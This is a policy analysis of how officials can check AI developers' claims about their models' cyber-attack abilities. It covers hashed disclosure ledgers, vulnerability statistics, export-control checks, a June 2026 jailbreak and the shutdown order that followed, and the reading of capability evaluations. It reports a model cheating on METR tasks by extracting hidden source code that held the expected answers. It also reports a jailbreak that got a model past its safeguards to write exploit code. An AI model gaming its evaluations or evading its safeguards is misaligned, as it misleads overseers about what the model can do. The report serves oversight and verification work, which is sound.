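2. It runs the document through a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. Anthropic uses a standard one called SHA-3. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a detailed document from its code, or to make a second document with the same code.
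3. It publishes the code and keeps the document secret.
4. Once it is safe to do so, it publishes the document. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the codes. If they match, this exact document existed when the code came out.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was published. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". Even a detailed report that matches its hash can be wrong.

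Since May, Anthropic has kept a public ledger with a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each hashed document, including the affected project, a description of the flaw, severity ratings and steps to reproduce it. The documents have no field for which model found the flaw, how many runs it took or how much people helped. So even if every hash matches its document, three of the six questions remain unanswered. A government negotiating a briefing could ask the company to add these details, and the session logs, to the document before hashing it. The details might still be false, but the company couldn't adjust them later to suit the government's questions.

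A company could also publish hashes of many documents and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic's rules partly prevent this by keeping every hash in the ledger. But Anthropic can mark an entry as withdrawn, for instance if the flaw was already known, the finding was retracted, or an edit to the report changed its hash. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the details, outsiders see only the hash and a date, so they can't tell whether Anthropic retracted the finding or just corrected a typo.

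The dates also need care. Anthropic (2026) explains on the dashboard hosting the ledger that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can rely only on the date when one of them first saw the hash. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only two bulk updates between May and early September. He also found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If a fix was public before the model found the flaw, the fix may have helped the model. A hash that an outsider saved before the fix could rule this out, but a date from Anthropic's records can't. Officials who receive a hash at a briefing should therefore save a dated copy that day.

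They should also agree on when the company will reveal the document. In April, Anthropic promised to do so within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, the deadline was no later than 20 August, so an official can now ask which of the 15 documents are public. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after the company's 90-day limit.

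### What the November totals cover

Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals for open-source software on 2 November 2026. *Maintainers* are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
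| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Not every row in the table is a subset of the one above, because the reported findings include some that were not confirmed. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings had been through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

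The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. That rate would be a good estimate for the other 31,590 only if the reviewed findings were a random sample. They weren't, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look critical or highly severe, which may be more or less likely to be real than the rest. The share of real flaws among all 37,966 findings could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed finding were false, to 99%, if every one were real. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the published counts alone can't narrow the range.

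"Real" is also a broad category. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if someone had already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

Anthropic's April extrapolation had the same weakness. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, those would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. A random sample of 198 would give the 89% a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the company had sent its most severe findings for review first, so that margin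 doesn't apply to the rest. Agreement about severity also doesn't measure how often the model raised a false alarm, as Schneier and Lie pointed out.

Six weeks later there were enough reviews to test the prediction. In an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and that people had since assessed. The assessors found that 90.6% were real but rated only 62.4% high or critical. Anyone who had relied on April's 89% to predict the share of severe findings that would be confirmed as severe would have overestimated it by more than 40%.

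By November the measured agreement was much higher. The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms placed 1,373 of those (96%) in the same two categories. The model may have improved, but the selection of findings had also changed. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic tries to report the most severe findings first, so those that the firms downgraded are less likely to be included.

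The firms judged 1,411 of these findings to be high or critical, including the few that Claude had rated lower. This makes April's claim of "thousands" plausible but doesn't quite confirm it, because the count is below two thousand and includes findings from other Claude models. Anthropic also says its partners found more than ten thousand such flaws in their own software, but outsiders can see very few of those.

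### The dispute over the numbers

Garrity has been the most persistent critic of these figures. In November he published VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which pointed out that the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, or 0.6% of all candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article, checked his figures against the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct, but disagreed with his interpretation. The 217 are the entries the ledger lists as "fixed", whereas Anthropic knows of 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch. That is 12% of the flaws maintainers had heard about. KIberblick also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its products in Garrity's post.

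Neither percentage is a good measure of what the model can do, because a real flaw may go unpatched when nobody has had time to fix it. The patches do set a minimum, since maintainers have changed their software in hundreds of cases after a report from Anthropic, and that is hard to explain unless its models find real problems in large numbers.

VulnCheck also counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue of security flaws, about 0.5% of all entries for the year, and found that attackers had used only two of these flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the warnings of danger were exaggerated, but it is weak evidence either way. Anthropic reports flaws privately so that developers can fix them before attackers learn about them. If this works, there would be few attacks even if the warnings were accurate.

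His doubts about the 94.2% are partly justified. He asked how the rate could rise from 90.8% in May while the ledger filled up with 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,650 duplicates. Part of the answer is that Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as valid. The company also disclosed in November that three of its totals had fallen since October, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates of its own findings. These included the total for direct, unreviewed reports but not the total for reviewed reports. This suggests that most of the duplicates came from findings the firms had never checked, so they may have had little effect on the 94.2%. But they are another reason not to apply that rate to unreviewed findings.

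A stronger criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. In September, Garrity looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that the model doesn't have when it makes its rating. This may well be true, but it means that a count of "high-severity" flaws based on the model's ratings overstates the danger as judged by the people who know the software.

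The number of vulnerabilities a model finds depends on what counts as "confirmed", as a scan of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, shows. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a report from a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing", though he also wrote that AI tools in general were now far better than traditional ones at finding vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that this was a single project, and other AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes in it.

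In November curl received 45 more claimed vulnerabilities through OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for maintainers who want findings that no human has reviewed. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but the curl team classed only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The success rate is 91% if any real bug counts and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, and Claude itself had rated all but one of the 45 as low severity, so the 11% rate probably doesn't apply to findings that Claude rates as severe.

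Anthropic had not responded to questions about VulnCheck's analysis when Poireault (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, but it had already addressed some of the points. In May it gave three reasons for the small number of patches: maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by late May, and even if all 629 patches were for those findings, most would still have had no known patch five months later. The third looks stronger, since some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. In October, Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

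That bottleneck explains why Anthropic can't review every finding, but it could learn a lot about the unreviewed ones from a small sample. If an outside firm checked 200 of them, chosen at random, it could estimate the share that are real flaws to within about seven percentage points at worst. A government could ask for this check as part of a briefing. Anthropic would first publish a hash of the complete numbered list of candidate findings, most of which are not on the ledger. Officials would then pick 200 numbers at random, and the company couldn't swap in better findings without changing the hash.

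## Ruling on declarations and checking later: export licensing

An export licensing officer is in a similar position to an official who has only a company's briefing to go on. The officer has to rule on a sale to a buyer abroad from papers the seller filled in, usually without seeing the goods or the buyer. In the United States, the State Department licenses most weapons exports and the Commerce Department licenses *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In the fiscal year that ended that September, it made only 54 checks abroad before ruling on a licence, or about one for every 565 applications.

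In an application, the exporter describes the item and matches it to an entry on the government's control list. Many entries depend on something an engineer can measure, such as how precisely a machine tool positions its cutting head. The exporter also names the *end user*, the party that will finally use the goods, and states their purpose. Officials can check these answers against each other and against what they know about the buyer. The bureau's guidance to exporters gives an example of a mismatch, in which a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. The exporter certifies that the application is true, and for some goods the foreign buyer must also sign. For many weapons, the buyer and end user promise not to resell or re-export the weapons without American permission.

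### Visits and lists

Most checking happens after the goods have left. The bureau completed 1,840 *end-use checks* in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The total is about six checks for every 100 applications, though some checks concerned goods that needed no licence.

The Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) explains how the checks work. Specialists pick shipments that look risky, and an officer visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and what the buyer is doing with them. A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules. An unfavourable rating means there are signs of a violation, such as goods passed on to someone else. If the officer can't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer won't cooperate or isn't at its address, the rating is "unverified".

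These audit results are for checks related to Russia and Belarus. The bureau was already refusing to license high-risk exports to both countries, so its specialists focused on goods that might reach them through a third country.

| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

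These percentages show that an inspector who fails to confirm a declaration usually can't tell whether it was true, and only occasionally finds signs of a violation. They don't show how often exporters or buyers lie, because the bureau was looking for suspicious shipments.

After an unfavourable or unverified check, specialists are supposed to put the buyer on an internal watch list. They are also supposed to open an investigative lead if the check was unfavourable, or nominate the buyer for the public Unverified List if it was unverified. American exporters can't use licence exemptions to sell to a company on that list, and they need a signed statement from it before shipping goods that require no licence. The United States often can't punish a foreign company for refusing to open its warehouse, but it can make the company's next purchase harder without proving that anything went missing.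 An outside government could, for example, similarly record an AI developer's claim as "unverified" and refuse to buy the model for its own use until the developer allows a check.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme makes similar checks on commercially exported weapons, and a larger share of them have unfavourable results. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that the share was more than one-third of cases closed in fiscal year 2024 and less than one-third in 2025. The programme also chooses its cases by risk, so they don't represent arms buyers in general. It appears to define "unfavourable" more broadly than Commerce does. The firm's summary for 2019, which puts the share above 40%, includes cases in which officials couldn't verify the application. By that definition, Commerce's figure for Russia and Belarus would be about 20%.

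### What the auditors found

The inspector general found weaknesses at almost every stage of the Russia and Belarus checks. One specialist looked for suspicious shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. Most specialists did not say they used the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Inspectors' evidence did not always reach the supervisors who approved the ratings, and specialists sometimes failed to open a lead after an unfavourable check.

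In June, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) reported a more basic failure in post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. Managers had not made sure that anyone had carried out the open checks that the auditors reviewed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) deals with weapons that the US government itself supplies, which Blue Lantern doesn't cover. The State Department is responsible for investigating misuse of these weapons but relies mainly on the Defense Department to spot it. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents.

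Enforcement is also slow. The bureau opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years the inspector general examined, and had closed only seven of them. A case generally takes four to five years. At that pace, an AI company that misled a government today might not be penalized until its model had been obsolete for years.

### What makes a declaration worth having

Despite these gaps, a licence application is better evidence than most briefings. It contains specific statements that could prove false, a named person signs them, and an inspector may later visit the buyer. Lying can also be very expensive. In February 2026 the bureau announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for exporting to a party on a US trade blacklist. In March, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers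 to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. These features make a false declaration less likely, which raises the likelihood ratio, so a declaration deserves more belief.

Declarations help most with claims about who will receive something and what it will be used for. A company knows whom it has given a model to, so a false answer is probably a lie or carelessness, and officials can ask the recipients. But a company may be honestly mistaken about what its model can do. Signing a statement that a model can't design a pathogen doesn't improve the company's tests, and officials have no agreed measurement to repeat, as they would for a machine tool.

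So officials at a briefing could ask for a signed declaration about recipients and use. An invented example:

> Between 1 September and 1 December 2026, the company gave version 3.2 without filters to the 14 organisations listed in the annex, for defensive security work only, and to nobody else outside the company. It will report any change within ten days and keep access records for two years. The agency may examine a sample of those records.

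Officials could call the 14 organisations and compare their answers with the records. Finding a fifteenth would be much harder, because the company could leave it out of the records too.

A false declaration also needs to carry a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information, but not for making a misleading remark at a voluntary briefing. A government without such a law could include the declaration in a contract to buy the company's services, and reserve the right to cancel and recover its money if the declaration is false.

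### Where the comparison with goods fails

An inspector can find machine tools, read their serial numbers and count them. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector who finds the original learns nothing about copies. A developer can also retrain a model or remove its filters after declaring it, and the server would look the same to a visitor.

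Providing a model through an API may involve no shipment. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that "access to capability" crosses the border, while the weights typically stay in the United States. This makes control easier in some ways, because the developer can log every request and cut off a customer in minutes, whereas nobody can switch off a machine tool in a foreign factory. But a licence for goods names a recipient, while a public AI service has a vast number of users whose nationality the developer may not know. The Commerce Department still applied export controls to such a service in June 2026.

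### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

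Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way to get round the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

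Commerce's directive to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally uses these letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers. This one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also calls the letter novel because it treated access through an API as an export. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

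### What the department acted on

The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary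 licence applications. Four members of Congress had already asked for the technical evaluations and the factual basis of the decision in a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the department has not released either.

The Amazon report is therefore the main evidence that outsiders can discuss, and much of what they know about it comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read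 the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

The report shows that someone could get past the safeguards in at least one case, which Anthropic accepts. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how much that matters. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. This suggests that officials were worried about everything the safeguards blocked, while Anthropic was judging the jailbreak by the answers it had produced. A useful test would be to try the same technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. If it failed on all of them, Anthropic would have a much stronger case that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its account does not describe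 such a test.

For foreign officials, the order is weak evidence that the models are as dangerous as Anthropic says. The US government might have issued the same order because it accepted Anthropic's own claim about the models' capabilities, or because it was irritated with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

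### What satisfied the department

The controls were lifted in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and kept the right to change the list at any time. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

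On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments in his letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The letter set no criteria for doing so, and the detailed terms are not public.

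Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block others. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the old safeguards were already very good, and it is harder to see what technical finding justified the order. Officials may still have valued the new filter as a sign that Anthropic was taking them seriously.

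The settlement looks a lot like an export licence, with approved recipients, promises about future conduct and a threat to withdraw permission. The published parts include nothing like an end-use check, although Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models.

### How the order delayed European testing

Shortly before the order, Anthropic and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were still working out how ENISA could use Mythos securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The order made it illegal to give ENISA access without a licence. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of getting one, as reported in The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission took its case to the White House.

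The Next Web's article lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access, but ENISA had probably never received it. On 1 July the Commission said Anthropic's invitation had not yet "concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, 90 days after the order. The controls were in force for the first 18 of those days, until 30 June. They can't fully explain the remaining 72 days, but they continued to affect access. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for its international partners, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only approved American organisations had the model at that stage. It also describes months of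 argument between Anthropic and the EU over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. It isn't clear from the public record how much of the delay was due to the controls and how much to this argument.

ENISA eventually got terms that limit it to defensive use, so the European agency is now the end user with a declared purpose. That purpose may not cover measuring how well Mythos 5 can attack a defended network.

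## Checking evaluations the developer ran

An agency that can't test how well a model can carry out attacks has to rely on the developer's own tests. Companies publish many of these, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long. Officials can't repeat the tests from a document like this, but they can often work out what each score measured, which can change what they should believe about the model.

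### Two exploits against 181

An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. In March, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had written working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had done so 181 times.

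The developer didn't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made to get its 181 successes. Opus succeeded twice, in at most about 1% of its attempts. At that rate, Mythos Preview would have needed about 18,000 attempts to succeed 181 times, which is hard to reconcile with the developer's description of the test as a rerun of the same experiment. So Mythos Preview was almost certainly much better at this task, but how much better is uncertain. It had about 90 times as many successes, but a model that averages anywhere from 0.2 to 7 successes could plausibly get two by luck. Even with equal numbers of attempts, the true ratio could be anything from about 25 to about 750.

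The figure also doesn't show that Mythos Preview can take over a Firefox user's computer. The target was a test program that imitates part of the browser but lacks its sandbox, the barrier between a hijacked web page and the rest of the machine. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the original test, says that Firefox's other defences would have been effective against Opus's exploits.

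An official should ask eight questions about any result like this. The table shows how far Anthropic's system card answers them for the Firefox test.

| Question | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Which checkpoint did the company test? | The final one, under a general rule for the whole document |
| Were the safeguards on? | Yes, under the same rule; no count of refusals |
| What tools and computing budget did the model have? | The JavaScript engine in an isolated container, and crashes that Opus 4.6 had found; no stated limit on time or cost |
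| How many attempts did it make? | 250, or five for each of 50 categories of crash |
| What counted as success? | 1 point for running any code the attacker chose, 0.5 for partial control, 0 for no progress |
| How uncertain is the score? | Not discussed in the text |
| Did the company set a threshold beforehand? | None stated for this test |
| Which tests did it run but not report? | Unknown, though it did report a variant without the two most exploitable flaws |

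If the 181 successes came from these 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%. But almost every successful run used the same two flaws, so the results are strong evidence that the model can exploit those two and weak evidence about any others. When Anthropic removed both flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. For an official who wants to know how the model would handle new flaws, the number of different flaws exploited (four against one) is more useful than the number of successes (181 against two).

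The missing budget could change the conclusion. The original test cost about $4,000 for several hundred runs, or at most about $20 each. If each Mythos Preview run cost $1,000, its exploits would be much less useful to a poor attacker. Refusals by Opus 4.6 could also explain part of the gap. Because Anthropic supplied the crashes, the test measured how well the models exploit flaws, not how well they find them.

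The original version also understated one model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws. After reading a few transcripts, the company guessed that Sonnet had identified those two as promising and then got stuck on them.

### One test, several scores

A different scoring rule can change an evaluation's result more than a new model does. In June, the testing nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than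 270. METR considered none of these figures robust.

How cheating was scored had mattered far less seven months earlier, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes with it counted as success. The 2025 result would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the scoring rule mattered by mid-2026.

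The number of attempts can be just as important. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had an independent 55.9% chance at every task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% of them within four. Sol mostly failed the same tasks again, so an attacker using it would gain much less from retrying than that calculation suggests.

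Companies also leave out tasks. Anthropic reported a perfect score for Mythos Preview on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, but ran only 35 of them because of "infrastructural constraints". If the model had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%. The omission hardly matters here, since Anthropic considers the test too easy to be informative. But readers know about it only because the company disclosed it. Drug companies have often published favourable trials and left others unpublished, and readers can't tell from a system card whether an AI company has done the same with its evaluations.

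Comparisons with older models need a separate check. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 system card that scores for older models still in service came from their latest versions, so they might differ from the scores published at launch. Companies also correct scores after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists a change from 70.7% to 70.6% on one test. That change is trivial, but the possibility of corrections is a good reason to save a dated copy.

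### Benchmarks that others can run

In May, Anthropic published better measurements of the same skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the first, ExploitBench, from 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. A program scores each exploit on 16 steps, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats the harder checks with the computer's memory rearranged, so a model can't pass by writing in an address it has seen. Every model uses the same software and gets 300 turns, with three attempts in each of two variants. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it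 under these conditions, though one did on two flaws when it used its own proprietary software. The top level means control of something like a browser tab, but not the whole computer.

This fills several gaps in the Firefox result, including the budget and the range of flaws. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The creators could catch marking errors and cheating, but they could not tell whether Anthropic had made extra runs and withheld them.

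ExploitGym, which several universities developed with contributions from AI company researchers, is much larger, with 898 flaws. The standard version gives a model two hours for each flaw, with some of the target's defences off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, against 15 for Opus 4.6, a lead of about ten to one. If any route into the target counts, the scores are 226 and 36, or about six to one. The broader count better reflects the danger, since an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the narrower one is a better test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

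Anthropic's own benchmark, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal from *smart contracts*, programs that hold cryptocurrency. The updated version has only 12 cases, all reported after the models' training data ends. Counting its best result in eight attempts, Mythos Preview stole $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. It led largely because it was the only model to exploit every case, so a few valuable contracts may account for much of the lead.

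Anthropic published the software and data for SCONE-bench, so anyone can repeat the method on any model they have access to. But repeating the Mythos Preview result requires access to that model, which few outsiders had. A government that gets even a few days with a restricted model could rerun a random sample of these tasks and compare the scores with the company's.

A government checking a developer's result should make sure it has the same benchmark. According to noze, OpenAI has an internal evaluation that shares the name ExploitBench with another benchmark and was built to avoid flaws that models might have seen in training. A model's score on one is weak evidence of its score on the other.

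### From a summary to full transcripts

How many of these problems a reviewer can catch depends on how much the company discloses.

| What the company discloses | What a reviewer can catch | What the reviewer can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A summary score | Conflicts with other published figures | Nearly everything about how the company got it |
| The method | Easy formats, small samples, missing defences | Broken questions and marking errors |
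| Example questions and a score for each task | Irrelevant questions; successes that come from only a few tasks | Cheating and refusals |
| An unredacted report, for one outside reviewer | Conclusions that rest on evidence the public can't see | Errors in the underlying runs |
| Full transcripts | Cheating, refusals, marking errors and weak elicitation | Runs the company left out |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover most of the eight questions above. A company also earns credit for including an example question, a comparison with human performance and the results that would have changed its conclusion. The standard grades only the reporting, so a bad test can score well if the company describes it fully.

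Some details could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. An outside government could offer to be that body even without access to the model.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen from among the most detailed at the time. The best-described test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude 4, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the companies gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

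These omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the rest. (On one test the experts had faced a harder format than the model did, which flatters the model.)

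An outside reviewer can sometimes see more than the public. Anthropic removes text from its public risk reports if it could help someone misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. After a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful to an official who can see only the redacted text. The official should still check which draft the reviewer read, because METR's second review of the sabotage report covered a version that Anthropic had not yet published.

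A developer's evidence can be weak even when it discloses everything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had agreed, and Anthropic had picked them at random from a large workforce, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed.

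### What an assurance is worth

A company that won't share its internal results may still agree to say whether they conflict with an outside evaluator's. OpenAI did this for METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It told METR that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them.

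The wording is open to interpretation. An internal score 50% higher than METR's might not "directly contradict" METR's result, and a technique that helps considerably might not help "drastically".

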